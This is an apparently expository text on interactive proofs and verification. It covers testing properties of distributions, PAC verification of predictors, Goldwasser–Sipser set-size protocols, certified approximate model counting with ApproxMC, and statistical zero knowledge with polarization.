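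Their proof shows that a tester could otherwise fake the prover. We can assume that the honest prover sends all its samples, because the verifier can then simulate anything else the prover would do with them. Suppose D is a distribution over a million outcomes, and a tester must decide whether it is uniform over half of them. The tester adds a second million outcomes to the domain and invents a distribution that is uniform over 500,000 of the new outcomes. It mixes this distribution equally with D and relabels all two million outcomes at random. If D is uniform over 500,000 outcomes, the mixture is uniform over a million.

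The tester now writes the prover's message using only the outcomes it invented, with the pattern of repeats that a real sample would have. It has enough invented outcomes for this if the honest prover draws fewer than 500,000 samples. The random labels prevent the verifier from telling the fake message from an honest sample of the whole mixture. If D is far from the property, a lying prover could send the fake message, so the verifier must reject it. The tester has used samples from D only to supply the verifier, so the verifier needs as many samples as a test does.

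Herman and Rothblum proved similar results for several other properties, including the probability that two samples match. Their results also apply to arguments. However, some properties allow savings for both parties. Goldreich and Rothblum (2025), in *On doubly-sublinear interactive proofs for distributions*, constructed an artificial example using polynomials over a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which ordinary algebra works. Suppose the field has n elements, and each outcome is a pair (x, y) of them. The claim is that all possible outcomes lie on the graph of a single polynomial of degree d, where d is much smaller than n.

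A tester that draws at most d samples can't check this claim, because the values of a random polynomial of degree d at any d points are independent and uniform, so the tester can't distinguish them from random values. For a fixed ε, the honest prover can use order d samples to find a polynomial that fits and send it to the verifier, which checks whether its own samples lie on the graph. About 30 samples are enough for ε = 0.1, however large d is, as when the verifier checks samples against a list of possible outcomes.

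In this basic version, learning the distribution is no harder than testing the property. Goldreich and Rothblum made learning harder by adding a random bit to each outcome x, with a bias that can depend on x in any way. Learning all these biases takes order n samples, but neither party needs to know them because the claim doesn't involve them.

Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum (2025), in *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, found a natural example, the claim that two unknown distributions are far apart rather than identical. The verifier sends samples, and the prover shows that it can tell which distribution they came from. With 10¹² outcomes and a fixed distance, the verifier could use about 10,000 samples. The honest prover could use about 10¹⁰, which is more than the roughly 10⁸ needed to decide the question without a prover but far fewer than the roughly 10¹² needed to learn the distributions.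 For the opposite claim, that the distributions are identical, the √N bound applies, so the verifier would need about a million samples.

### Checking that a predictor is nearly the best in its class

A company that trains a predictor may claim that no other predictor in the same class would do much better. The verifier can estimate the predictor's own error rate using on the order of 1/ε² labeled examples. The rest of the claim is harder to check because it concerns every other predictor in the class.

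Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff introduced PAC verification for such claims in 2021. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. With high probability, the verifier must obtain a predictor whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class or, if the prover is dishonest, either obtain such a predictor or reject. The aim is for the verifier to use fewer labeled examples than it would need to learn a predictor alone.

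Learning a class of predictors with VC dimension d takes order d/ε² examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that predictors in the class can label in every possible way. For example, it is 2k for predictors that answer "yes" when a number falls in one of k intervals and "no" otherwise. These predictors can label any 2k numbers in every possible way, because even alternating labels need only k intervals. They cannot do this for 2k + 1 numbers, because alternating labels that begin and end with "yes" need k + 1 intervals.

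Verification takes far fewer for this class. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (July 2026) derives a protocol from a weaker kind of distribution testing. Total variation distance considers every possible event, but the verifier only needs to know whether two distributions differ on events that matter for the class. The paper calls the largest such difference the fooling distance. In the protocol, the prover sends its predictor and a description of the whole distribution of labeled examples. The verifier does two things:

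1. It uses its own examples to test whether any predictor in the class would have a noticeably different error rate under the true distribution than under the description.
2. It calculates whether the prover's predictor is nearly the best under the description, which takes no examples.

If both checks pass, the predictor is also nearly the best under the true distribution. For k intervals, the first check takes on the order of √k/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, with k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10,000 examples, compared with two million for learning. The protocol reduces only the number of examples, because the prover still sends a description of the whole distribution.

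In 2023, Mutreja and Shafer gave a protocol for intervals that used order √k/ε^2.5 examples. They also proved that verification takes at least order √d/ε² examples for a class of VC dimension d, so the new protocol for intervals is optimal up to a constant factor.

The reduction is smaller for other classes. For predictors that output "yes" inside k separate rectangles, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* gives a protocol whose complexity grows as k^(6/7), multiplied by powers of log k and 1/ε. When k is 10,000, k^(6/7) is only 3.7 times smaller than k, and the logarithmic factors outweigh that reduction. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

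By the simulation argument, a prover can't help in a class with two predictors, "always yes" and "always no". Suppose the true share of "yes" labels is either 51% or 49%, and the verifier needs an error rate within one percentage point of the best, so it must choose the right predictor. Given any protocol, the verifier could simulate the honest prover for the 51% case and so distinguish the two cases without a prover. Distinguishing them takes on the order of 10,000 examples, as many as learning does.

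A similar argument gives a limit for richer classes. Suppose a class is flexible enough that, on m random inputs labeled by coin flips, some predictor in it does noticeably better than chance. Now suppose there are two sources of examples. The first flips a new coin to label every example, while the second uses only m fixed inputs and labels each with a single coin flip that never changes. No predictor beats chance on the first source, but some predictor in the class does on the second. A verifier can't tell the sources apart until it sees the same input more than once, which takes about √m examples. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* uses this idea to prove that a verifier needs on the order of √m examples if it must be safe for every distribution of inputs, even if it only has to accept honest provers for one known distribution.

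The hash-tree argument can check a different claim, that a predictor is nearly the best on a fixed training set. Herman and Rothblum treat the training set as a uniform distribution over its N examples. The property to verify is that the prover's reported error rate is close to the lowest that any predictor in the class achieves on these examples. For a training set of 100 million examples and ε = 0.1, the verifier needs to draw about a million examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method assumes that the training algorithm always finds a nearly optimal predictor and runs in polynomial time. Training a large neural network has no such guarantee, and a predictor that is best on its training set may do badly on new data.

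If the verifier can also run the predictor on inputs of its choice, it can check claims about how the predictor behaves. For example, a lender may claim that a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal. The verifier must reject if every rule that satisfies this condition disagrees with the lender's model on more than a fraction ε of real applications. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (Aaronson, Gur and colleagues, 2023) gives a proof for all properties of this kind that circuits of very low depth can decide. With N possible applications and ε of at least 1/√N, the verifier needs on the order of √N runs of the model and √N sampled applications, and the two sides exchange about √N bits. The verifier doesn't need to know the distribution of real applications, but the proof assumes that the prover can't see which inputs the verifier tries. This assumption fails if the lender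 runs the model on its own servers, because it would see every input.

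## Proving that a set is large or small

A verifier that can examine outcomes one at a time can check claims about sets far too large to list. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits as input, and S is the set of inputs that make it output 1. The verifier can test whether a string is in S by running the circuit once, but it can't try all 2¹⁰⁰ strings. A prover claims that S has at least 2⁶⁰ members. Random sampling is a poor way to check this, because if S has exactly 2⁶⁰ members, a random string is in S with probability 2⁻⁴⁰, and the verifier would need about a trillion runs to expect one hit.

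*Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser and Sipser, 1989) gives a protocol that checks a claim about the size of a set S with a few hundred short challenges. In each challenge, the verifier asks the prover for a member of S that has a particular hash under a random hash function.

### Pairwise independent hashing

A hash function maps n-bit strings to shorter ℓ-bit strings. This protocol needs no cryptographic assumption, unlike the hash tree used to commit to a distribution. The verifier only needs a family of functions from which it picks one at random.

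The family is pairwise independent if, for any two different inputs x and x′, the values h(x) and h(x′) are uniform and independent when h is chosen at random from the family. For any targets y and y′, the probability that h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′ is therefore 1/2^(2ℓ).

*Computational Complexity* (Arora and Barak, 2007) describes a standard construction. The verifier treats the strings as elements of a finite field with 2ⁿ elements, picks a and b from the field at random, and computes h(x) = ax + b. If it needs only ℓ < n bits of output, it keeps the first ℓ.

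The same construction works with remainders modulo 5, where there are 25 choices of a and b. Suppose we want h(1) = 3 and h(2) = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives a = −3, which is 2 modulo 5, and then b = 1. Exactly one of the 25 choices works, and the same is true for any two different inputs and any targets. The values at three inputs aren't independent, since h(1) and h(2) determine h(3), but the protocol only needs independence between pairs.

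### The lower-bound protocol

The prover claims that S has at least K members, and the verifier wants to reject if S has at most K/2. They choose ℓ so that 2^ℓ is between 2K and 4K.

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h from n bits to ℓ bits and a random target y of ℓ bits. It sends both to the prover.
2. The prover looks for a member x of S with h(x) = y and sends it, along with a certificate of membership if the verifier needs one.
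3. The verifier checks that x is in S and that h(x) = y.

Let q = K/2^ℓ, which is between 1/4 and 1/2. If S has at most K/2 members, their hashes cover at most K/2 of the 2^ℓ possible targets. The verifier picks y independently of h, so the probability that some member hashes to y is at most q/2. This bound holds for every prover, because a prover can succeed only if such a member exists.

If S has at least K members, take any K of them. Each hashes to y with probability 1/2^ℓ, and these probabilities add up to q. The sum overstates the chance of at least one hit, because it counts a case in which two members both hit y twice. Subtracting the probability of a double hit for every pair removes at least the excess. There are fewer than K²/2 pairs, and by pairwise independence each has probability 1/2^(2ℓ), so the total to subtract is less than q²/2. The prover therefore succeeds with probability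 at least

q − q²/2 = q(1 − q/2) ≥ 3q/4,

where the last step uses the fact that q is at most 1/2.

For K = 2⁶⁰, the parties can use ℓ = 61, which makes q = 1/2. An honest prover with a true claim then succeeds with probability at least 37.5%, while a prover whose set has at most 2⁵⁹ members succeeds with probability at most 25%. One challenge can't reliably distinguish these cases, so the verifier issues 200 and accepts if the prover meets at least 63 of them. The expected number of successes is at least 75 if the claim is true and at most 50 if S is half the claimed size. The standard deviations are between 6 and 7, and each kind of error has a probability below 4%.

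The verifier can send all 200 challenges at once, because a prover gains nothing by considering them together. Each challenge is 261 bits and each answer is 100 bits, so the whole exchange is about nine kilobytes. A claim that the set has 2⁹⁰ members would need the same number of challenges.

The honest prover may need a lot of computation, since it has to find a member of S with a prescribed hash. Arora and Barak point out that this seems harder than deciding whether the original claim is true.

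A factor of two is a coarse guarantee, but the parties can sharpen it by applying the protocol to lists of members of S. There are |S|⁸ lists of eight members, with repeats allowed. A 10% exaggeration of |S| becomes a factor of 1.1⁸, or about 2.1, in the number of lists, which the protocol can detect. Detecting a 1% exaggeration takes lists of 70 members. To tell 2⁶⁰ members from 2⁶⁰ − 1, the lists would need nearly 10¹⁸ entries, so this method can't verify an exact count.

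### The upper-bound protocol and its secret

To check a claim that S is small, the verifier needs a task that is easy only when S has few members. Hitting a target doesn't work, because a prover could deliberately fail to find members of a large set. Holenstein and Künzler (2013), in *A Protocol for Generating Random Elements with their Probabilities*, trace the solution to a protocol by Fortnow, which Aiello and Håstad later used. The protocol requires the verifier to have a uniformly random member x of S that the prover doesn't know.

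1. The verifier picks a random hash function h and sends h and h(x).
2. The prover names a member of S.
3. The verifier accepts if the prover named x.

Suppose j members of S have the announced hash. They are all equally likely to be x, so the prover picks the right one with probability 1/j. The chance that x has this hash is j/|S|, so this hash contributes 1/|S| to the prover's overall probability of success, whatever j is. The overall probability is therefore the number of distinct hashes among the members of S, divided by |S|.

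For example, the claim might be that S has at most 2⁶⁰ members, with ℓ = 60. If S actually has 2⁶² members, there are at most 2⁶⁰ different hashes, so the prover succeeds with probability at most 1/4. If the claim is true, the expected number of pairs with matching hashes is less than |S|²/2⁶¹, which is at most |S|/2. Each such pair reduces the number of different hashes by at most one, so an honest prover succeeds with probability at least 1/2. If the verifier runs 60 rounds, each with a new secret member, and requires at least 23 successes, the chance of accepting the false claim and the chance of rejecting the true one are each less than 3%.

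If the prover knew x, it could name x every time, regardless of the hash or the size of S. The same reasoning underlies the test in which Biswas and colleagues hide one real sample among uniformly chosen outcomes. x must also be uniformly random in S, because otherwise a prover could do well on a large set by guessing the most likely members.

A verifier with circuit access to a distribution can generate the secret that the upper-bound protocol needs. It runs the circuit on a secret random n-bit string r and announces the outcome z. Given z, r is uniformly random among the strings that produce z, and the number of such strings divided by 2ⁿ is the probability of z. The parties can therefore use the lower-bound protocol to show that z is at least as likely as claimed, and the upper-bound protocol to show that it is not much more likely. Holenstein and Künzler describe a refinement by Haitner,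 Mahmoody and Xiao that gives the verifier a random outcome and its probability to within a factor close to 1, whatever the prover does.

### Why smallness is harder to prove than largeness

An upper-bound protocol that worked for every checkable set, without a secret member, would be much more useful. There is strong evidence that no such protocol exists with a fixed number of rounds:

1. Suppose there is one. The prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier that a set has at most K members, and the verifier catches the lie if the set is 1,000 times larger.
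2. Take any Boolean formula, and let S be the set of assignments that satisfy it. Checking membership is easy.
3. Add ten variables that the formula doesn't use. Every satisfying assignment becomes 1,024 assignments, while a formula with none still has none.
4. The prover can now show that the formula has no solution by showing that the enlarged set has at most one member.
5. Every problem in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates, can be efficiently converted into the question of whether a formula has no solution. So all of coNP would have interactive proofs with a fixed number of rounds, and these can be reduced to a random message from the verifier and one reply, which puts coNP in AM.
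6. Boppana, Håstad and Zachos proved in 1987 that if AM contains coNP, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level.

The polynomial hierarchy classifies statements by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every". The second level includes statements such as "there is a move x such that, for every reply y, the player wins", as well as statements that begin with "for every" and continue with "there is". If the hierarchy collapsed, further alternations beyond some level would not express any new problems.

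Arora and Barak prove a version of the last step. Take the statement "there is an x such that φ(x, y) holds for every y", where φ is easy to check. For a fixed x, the claim about every y is in coNP, so by assumption it has a proof in which the verifier sends random bits r and the prover sends one reply a. We can make true claims always pass and false ones pass with probability below 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the length of x. If the whole statement is false, the claim is false for each of the 2ⁿ possible x. Their probabilities of passing add up to less than 1, so for at least one r all of them fail. The statement is therefore true exactly when, for every r, there are an x and an a that pass. Any statement at the second level can thus be rewritten with "for every" and "there is" in the opposite order, and longer chains of these quantifiers then shorten to two as well.

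Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse, but nobody has proved it, so the barrier is conditional. It also depends on the number of rounds. The sumcheck protocol, which takes about one round per variable, can prove an exact count, including zero. The barrier doesn't apply to the upper-bound protocol with a secret member, because a verifier that holds a member of S already knows that S isn't empty.

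One way to show that S is small without secrecy is to prove that the rest of the domain is large. If 1,000 strings are possible and at least 900 are outside S, then S has at most 100 members. But the lower-bound protocol controls only relative error, so ruling out a single member among 2¹⁰⁰ strings would require measuring the size of the complement to within one part in 2¹⁰⁰. The approach can still work when the verifier has reliable information about the sizes of several sets. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (Holenstein and Künzler, 2013) replaced an earlier protocol that seemed to need private coins with a public-coin protocol that runs after the verifier has checked a histogram of the distribution.

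### Turning private coins into public ones

Goldwasser and Sipser used the lower-bound protocol to prove a more general result, that an interactive proof about a known input doesn't need secret coins. Their idea is easiest to see for the claim that two graphs, G₁ and G₂, are not isomorphic, meaning that no relabeling of the vertices turns one into the other.

In the private-coin proof that two graphs aren't isomorphic, the verifier secretly picks one of them at random, shuffles its vertices, and asks the prover which graph it was. A powerful prover can always tell if the graphs aren't isomorphic, but can only guess if they are. The verifier has to keep its coin flips private because they would reveal which graph it picked.

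Goldwasser and Sipser's method instead counts the different shuffled graphs the verifier could have sent. A graph with ten vertices and no symmetries has 10! = 3,628,800 relabeled versions. If G₁ and G₂ aren't isomorphic, there are twice that many versions in total, because no version of one is a version of the other. If they are isomorphic, the two collections are the same. The prover can certify that a graph belongs to either collection by giving the relabeling, so the parties can use the lower-bound protocol to tell the two cases apart, and the verifier keeps nothing secret. For graphs with symmetries, which have fewer versions, the parties count pairs of a version and one of its symmetries to restore the factor of two.

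For other private-coin proofs, the prover has to show that the verifier would have accepted on many of its possible coin strings. It can't just list accepting strings, because its reply in the original protocol could depend only on the verifier's message, not on the coins. The public-coin version therefore uses two nested lower bounds. Suppose the private verifier tosses 20 coins, sends one of 1,024 messages, and receives a reply. Each message comes from 1,024 of the roughly one million coin strings, and the verifier always accepts an honest prover whose claim is true.

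1. The verifier sends a random hash function and target for messages. The prover answers with a possible message that hits the target and with its reply to that message.
2. The verifier sends another hash function and target, this time for coin strings. The prover answers with a coin string that hits the target, produces the chosen message, and makes the private verifier accept the reply.

With 11-bit hashes, an honest prover passes both steps with probability at least (3/8)², or about 14%. If the claim is false and the private verifier would accept with probability at most 1/1,024, then at most 1,024 coin strings lead to acceptance, even with the best reply to every message. At most 32 messages can therefore have 32 or more accepting strings each. The chance that one of these messages hits the first target is at most 32/2,048, or 1.6%. If the prover uses any other message, it passes the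 second step with probability below 1.6%. Its total chance of passing both steps is therefore at most about 3%, and repeating the protocol lets the verifier distinguish this from 14%.

Messages usually differ in how many coin strings produce them, so in the general method the prover first groups the messages by that number, as a bucket histogram groups outcomes. The prover only needs to prove lower bounds, because claiming that the probability of acceptance is high amounts to claiming that a set is large.

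According to Arora and Barak, the conversion adds only two messages. However, the private-coin proof must already be extremely reliable. In the version that Holenstein and Künzler state, a one-round proof with 100 coins must have an error probability of at most 10⁻²⁴, so it usually has to be repeated many times first. For proofs with a fixed number of rounds, their own conversion runs the private verifier only once and increases the error by an arbitrarily small constant, but it turns k rounds into 4k + 3.

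The conversion requires the verifier to check that a given coin string would have produced a given message. It fails for the isolated-elements protocol because the messages there also depend on samples, and the verifier can't check that samples proposed by the prover are typical of an unknown distribution.

### Approximate counting with an oracle

A computer with access to an oracle that correctly answers any question in NP could play both parts of the lower-bound protocol. It would choose h and y, then ask the oracle whether any member of S hashes to y. The answer is nearly always yes when 2^ℓ is much smaller than |S|, and rarely yes once 2^ℓ grows well past |S|, so the computer can estimate |S| to within a constant factor by finding the values of ℓ where the answers change. It can use lists of members to make the estimate more precise.

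For any set in which membership is easy to check, a randomized algorithm with an NP oracle can estimate the set's size to within a factor of 1 + ε, in time polynomial in the length of the strings and 1/ε. This is the usual randomized form of a theorem that Larry Stockmeyer proved in 1983. Exact counting is #P-complete, so approximation appears to be much easier.

The oracle gives an upper bound as well as a lower one without contradicting the barrier, because the computer accepts the oracle's no answers without proof. A prover can justify a yes by naming a member of S, but has no general short way to justify a no.

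Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Formally Certified Approximate Model Counting* that deterministic algorithms for approximate counting need a stronger oracle, one for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and haven't led to practical programs as the randomized approach has.

### ApproxMC

The program ApproxMC estimates how many assignments satisfy a Boolean formula, using a SAT solver in place of the oracle. A SAT solver searches for a satisfying assignment or shows that none exists. The search can take exponential time, but modern solvers handle many large formulas that arise in practice.

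The program builds its hash function from random parity constraints. For each constraint, it picks each variable with probability 1/2, then tosses a coin to decide whether the number of true variables among those picked must be odd or even. Each assignment satisfies the constraint with probability 1/2, independently of any other given assignment. Each constraint therefore removes about half of the remaining solutions.

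In each round, ApproxMC adds constraints until fewer than a threshold number of solutions remain. If c solutions remain after m constraints, the round's estimate is c × 2ᵐ. The program returns the median estimate of several rounds. The default target is a result within a factor of 1.8 of the true count with probability at least 80%, which takes a threshold of 73 and nine rounds. A single round misses by more than that factor with probability at most 36%. The median can miss by that much only if at least five of the nine rounds do, which has probability at most 19%. With seven rounds, this bound would be 22%, above the 20% allowed.

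Tan and colleagues give an example with 180 solutions, for which ApproxMC returns an estimate of 184. It comes from a round in which 46 solutions remain after two constraints. The guarantee allows any estimate from 100 to 324.

### What a certificate for an approximate count contains

A user of ApproxMC has to trust both the mathematical analysis and a large, heavily optimized program. Tan and colleagues addressed these separately. They proved the accuracy guarantee once in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and then designed a certificate for each run. An untrusted counter produces the certificate, which contains the following for each round:

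- the number of constraints, m
- at least 73 different solutions that satisfy the first m − 1 constraints
- all the solutions that satisfy all m constraints, of which there must be fewer than 73

The checker substitutes each solution into the formula and the constraints. Confirming 73 solutions gives a lower bound, which proves that m − 1 constraints were too few. The other list needs an upper bound, because the counter might have left out some solutions. The checker excludes the listed solutions from the formula, has a SAT solver produce a proof that no others exist, and passes this proof to a formally verified program. The method avoids the barrier because such a proof may be very long. Each round needs only one, so the default settings require nine, however many variables the formula has.

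After this check, the user knows that the reported number is what the algorithm should return for these random constraints. Whether it is close to the true count still depends on which constraints were drawn. Tan and colleagues call this verification "modulo randomness", and it assumes a trusted source of random bits. They prove that, whatever the counter does, the checker accepts an inaccurate count with probability at most δ, which is 20% by default. Reducing δ to 0.1% would take about 120 rounds by the same median calculation.

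This is a soundness guarantee like those for interactive proofs, and it has the same limits. A dishonest counter sees the random bits before it produces its certificate, so it could submit a valid certificate only when those bits lead to an inaccurate estimate. The checker would rarely accept, but every count it accepted would be wrong. A user who retried with new random bits after each failure would eventually accept a wrong count, and so would a user who let the counter choose the bits.

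In tests on 1,896 formulas, ApproxMC counted 1,211 within 5,000 seconds each. The version that writes certificates counted 1,202, and the checker fully certified 1,018 of those, or 85%. It ran out of memory or time on the rest. Checking took 4.6 times as long as counting, on average. The work also uncovered errors that neither the developers nor users had reported. The SAT solver mishandled some parity constraints, ApproxMC drew its random bits with a slight bias, and the published analysis omitted a condition.

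### From formulas to small neural networks, and exact certificates

*Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) extends this method to networks in which every neuron outputs a single bit. Its queries count the inputs near a given one that change the network's answer. The count shows how common such inputs are, which is often more informative than checking whether any exist, since trained networks usually have some. The same kind of count can support a claim about a failure rate.

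Translating such a network into an ordinary formula can produce millions of variables and clauses for only a few hundred neurons. Yang and colleagues instead extended the solver and the proof checker to handle each neuron directly. They fully certified 86% of the counting queries in their benchmark, compared with 4% using translation. The accuracy settings were again a factor of 1.8 and an error probability of up to 20%.

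Certificates can also establish exact counts, with no random bits and no error probability. Fichte and Szeider (2026), in *count-catcher*, turn such certificates into theorems in Lean, another program that checks mathematical proofs. Each certificate contains a circuit whose structure makes counting easy and a proof that the circuit is equivalent to the formula. They used this to prove that there are exactly 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8-by-8 grids with each of eight symbols once in every row and column. The certificates took up 7.9 terabytes. The user still has to trust Lean's core, its compiler and the software that runs the compiled checker. Fichte and Szeider found that an earlier, unverified checker reported the wrong count for 7 of 91 certificates.

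## Proving that two distributions differ: statistical zero knowledge

The private-coin proof that two graphs aren't isomorphic also works for probability distributions. A prover claims that two distributions, P and Q, are far apart, and the verifier tests whether the prover can tell their samples apart:

1. The verifier flips a secret coin and draws one outcome, from P on heads and from Q on tails.
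2. It sends the outcome to the prover.
3. The prover names a distribution, and the verifier checks the answer against its coin.

An honest prover names whichever distribution makes the outcome more likely. Suppose P gives four outcomes probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, while Q gives each of them 0.25. The prover answers "P" for the first two outcomes and "Q" for the others. It is correct for 70% of the draws from P and 50% of the draws from Q, which makes it correct 60% of the time overall.

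In general, a strategy for the prover amounts to a set S of outcomes for which it answers "P". It is right with probability P(S) when the draw comes from P and with probability 1 − Q(S) when it comes from Q. The average is

½·P(S) + ½·(1 − Q(S)) = ½ + ½·(P(S) − Q(S)).

The total variation distance d is the largest possible value of P(S) − Q(S), so the best strategy succeeds with probability (1+d)/2. Choosing at random among several sets does no better than using the best of them.

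Suppose the prover claims that d is at least 0.5, and the verifier wants to reject if d is at most 0.1. The prover can answer correctly 75% of the time if the claim is true, but at most 55% of the time if d is at most 0.1. If the verifier runs 100 rounds and requires at least 66 correct answers, each kind of error has probability below 2%. The number of outcomes, N, affects only the length of the messages.

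### What the verifier learns

If P and Q have no outcomes in common, an honest prover always answers correctly, so the verifier knows every answer in advance because it flipped the coin. It could write a record of the conversation without the prover by flipping a coin, drawing an outcome, and filling in the correct answer. A procedure that writes such records is called a simulator. Here its records have exactly the same distribution as real ones, so the verifier learns nothing from the conversation except that the claim is true.

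When d is below 1, an honest prover sometimes answers wrongly, but the simulator never does. For one round, the distance between simulated and real records is the probability of a wrong answer, (1−d)/2. With d = 0.5, this is 25%, and the verifier learns from each wrong answer that the outcome is at least as likely under the distribution it was not drawn from. With d = 1 − 2⁻⁴⁰, a prover would probably make no mistakes in a million rounds, and the verifier would learn almost nothing.

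Statistical zero knowledge (SZK) is the class of problems with interactive proofs that have an efficient simulator of this kind. For every true claim, the distance between simulated and real records must be negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial in the input length. The simulator can write equally convincing records for a false claim because it has access to the verifier's coins. This doesn't affect soundness, since a prover can't see those coins in a real conversation.

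The argument assumes an honest verifier, who follows the protocol but may study the conversation afterwards. A dishonest verifier could send an outcome it chose itself, and the prover's answer would show which distribution makes that outcome more likely. This weakness is avoidable for claims about circuits. In *Comparing Entropies in Statistical Zero-Knowledge with Applications to the Structure of SZK*, Goldreich and Vadhan (1998) combined their results with earlier ones to show that every problem with a proof that is zero-knowledge against an honest verifier also has one that is zero-knowledge against any verifier.

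### Statistical Difference and polarization

Sahai and Vadhan introduced the problem Statistical Difference in *A Complete Problem for Statistical Zero Knowledge* (2000). The input is two circuits that each turn uniformly random bits into an outcome. The answer is "yes" if the distance between their distributions is at least 2/3 and "no" if it is at most 1/3. Either answer is acceptable if the distance is in between.

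The one-sample protocol can verify a "yes", but at distance 2/3 an honest prover may be wrong one time in six, which is too often for zero knowledge. So the parties first polarize the circuits, converting them into a new pair. Polarization combines two operations to bring a distance above an upper threshold α very close to 1 and a distance below a lower threshold β very close to 0.

The XOR step reduces every distance. To sample from the new version of P, the verifier picks ℓ random bits with an even number of ones, then draws from P for each 0 and from Q for each 1. To sample from the new version of Q, it does the same with an odd number of ones. If any one of the ℓ draws gives the prover no information about whether it came from P or Q, the prover can only guess whether the number of ones was odd or even.

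To find the new distance, let θ be the probability that a given outcome came from P minus the probability that it came from Q. The best guess about its source is right with probability (1+|θ|)/2, so d is the average of |θ|. For ℓ independent draws, the probabilities of "even" and "odd" differ by the product of the θs. The average absolute value of this product is d^ℓ, which is therefore the new distance.

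The repetition step increases distances by drawing m outcomes from the same distribution. If the original distance is d, the new distance is at most m·d and at least 1 − 2·exp(−m·d²/2). The table shows the results of applying the two steps to thresholds of 0.9 and 0.3.

| Step | Distance if the pair is far apart | Distance if the pair is close |
|---|---|---|
| Start | At least 0.9 | At most 0.3 |
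| XOR of 6 draws | At least 0.53 | At most 0.00073 |
| 100 repetitions | At least 0.9999985 | At most 0.073 |
| XOR of 4 results | At least 0.999994 | At most 0.000028 |

Each sample from the final pair uses 6 × 100 × 4 = 2,400 draws from the original one.

This works because some number of repetitions, m, is large enough to separate a pair that started at distance α but small enough to keep a pair that started at β close. The first XOR step changes these distances to α^ℓ and β^ℓ. Separating the first pair may then take on the order of 1/α^(2ℓ) repetitions, and the second is sure to stay close only if m is well below 1/β^ℓ. Both conditions can hold only if α² is greater than β, and the number of draws needed rises steeply as α² approaches β. For thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, where α² is 4/9, the same bounds require several hundred million draws to get a similar result.

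Two pairs of distributions at the same distance can end up at very different distances after repeated sampling, which is why α has to be squared. Suppose P is a coin that lands heads 75% of the time and Q is one that lands heads 25% of the time. Their distance is 0.5, but no single toss identifies the coin with certainty. In a second pair, each distribution outputs a blank 70% of the time and otherwise a name unique to it, so any draw that isn't blank identifies the distribution. This pair starts at a distance of only 0.3, but after ten draws it is at 0.97, while the coins are at 0.90. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, α² is 0.25, which is less than β, so the condition fails.

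### Attempts to weaken the condition

*Statistical Difference Beyond the Polarizing Regime* (Berman, Degwekar and colleagues, 2019) replaced total variation distance with triangular discrimination, which is half the sum of (P(x) − Q(x))²/(P(x) + Q(x)) over all outcomes x. This equals the average of θ², whereas total variation distance, d, is the average of |θ|. Triangular discrimination is 0.25 for the two coins and 0.3 for the printed names, so it ranks these pairs in the same order as repetition does. It lies between d² and d.

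Berman and colleagues proved that polarization works for any two thresholds on triangular discrimination that differ by at least 1 over a polynomial, unless the thresholds are extremely close to 0 or 1. For total variation distance, this means α² can exceed β by as little as 1 over a polynomial, while Sahai and Vadhan's proof dealt with constant gaps. The result also covers some cases in which α² is less than β. For example, it can separate a pair that prints names half the time from one that prints them a third of the time. Their total variation distances are 1/2 and 1/3, so α² is 1/4, which is less than β. The result still applies because triangular discrimination equals total variation distance for such pairs, which leaves a gap of 1/6.

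An earlier result also relies on outcomes that reveal which distribution they came from. *The role of help in Classical and Quantum Zero-Knowledge* (2007) studies a problem in which close pairs have a small total variation distance, while in far pairs a draw from one distribution must have at least a certain probability of being impossible under the other. With this stricter condition on far pairs, polarization works for thresholds of 0.3 and 0.1, even though 0.3² is less than 0.1.

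It is still unknown whether polarization is possible for total variation distance whenever α exceeds β. Holenstein and Renner proved in 2005 that α² must exceed β for any method that only chooses which circuits to sample and outputs the samples, possibly with extra random bits. The XOR and repetition steps are of this kind, and so is the method of Berman and colleagues. Their result is consistent with the 2005 proof because the distributions in that proof lack the gap in triangular discrimination that their method requires. *Quantum state testing beyond the polarizing regime and quantum triangular discrimination* (2023) shows a similar difference for quantum states. Its polarization result for trace distance, the quantum counterpart of total variation distance, requires α² > β, while its result for a measurement-based version of triangular discrimination requires only a modest gap between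 α and β.

A prover can certify the distance between two circuits' distributions without polarization, if the proof doesn't have to be zero-knowledge. Berman and colleagues give a public-coin protocol with a constant number of rounds:

1. The verifier draws many outcomes, choosing a circuit at random each time, and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover states θ for each outcome. For example, if an outcome comes from 300 input strings of one circuit and 100 of the other, θ is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.
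3. The prover supports these statements with the lower-bound protocol for set sizes. In this example, nearly all long lists of strings that produce the outcome contain about 75% from the first circuit. Lists with a noticeably different share are extremely rare, so a prover who states the wrong θ would have to claim that a small set is large.
4. The verifier averages |θ| to get the distance.

In step 3, the verifier also needs to know how many strings typically produce an outcome. This follows from the entropy of the outcomes, which the prover certifies with an existing protocol. The verifier's running time is polynomial in the circuit sizes and 1/δ, where δ is the accuracy. So when two distributions are given as circuits, the prover can certify either that they are close or that they are far apart. If a statistical zero-knowledge proof could also distinguish any two thresholds with a noticeable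 gap, polarization would be possible for those thresholds too.

### Entropy Difference

Goldreich and Vadhan introduced a second problem about two circuits, X and Y, called Entropy Difference. The answer is "yes" if the entropy of X's output exceeds that of Y's by more than one bit, and "no" if Y's exceeds X's by more than one bit.

Entropy Difference is complete for SZK, meaning that it is in SZK and every problem in SZK can be efficiently converted into it. The conversion uses the simulator. When a claim is false, the simulator might still produce convincing records, but only if the prover's messages depend on coins that the verifier hasn't revealed yet. Goldreich and Vadhan detect this dependence by measuring entropy.

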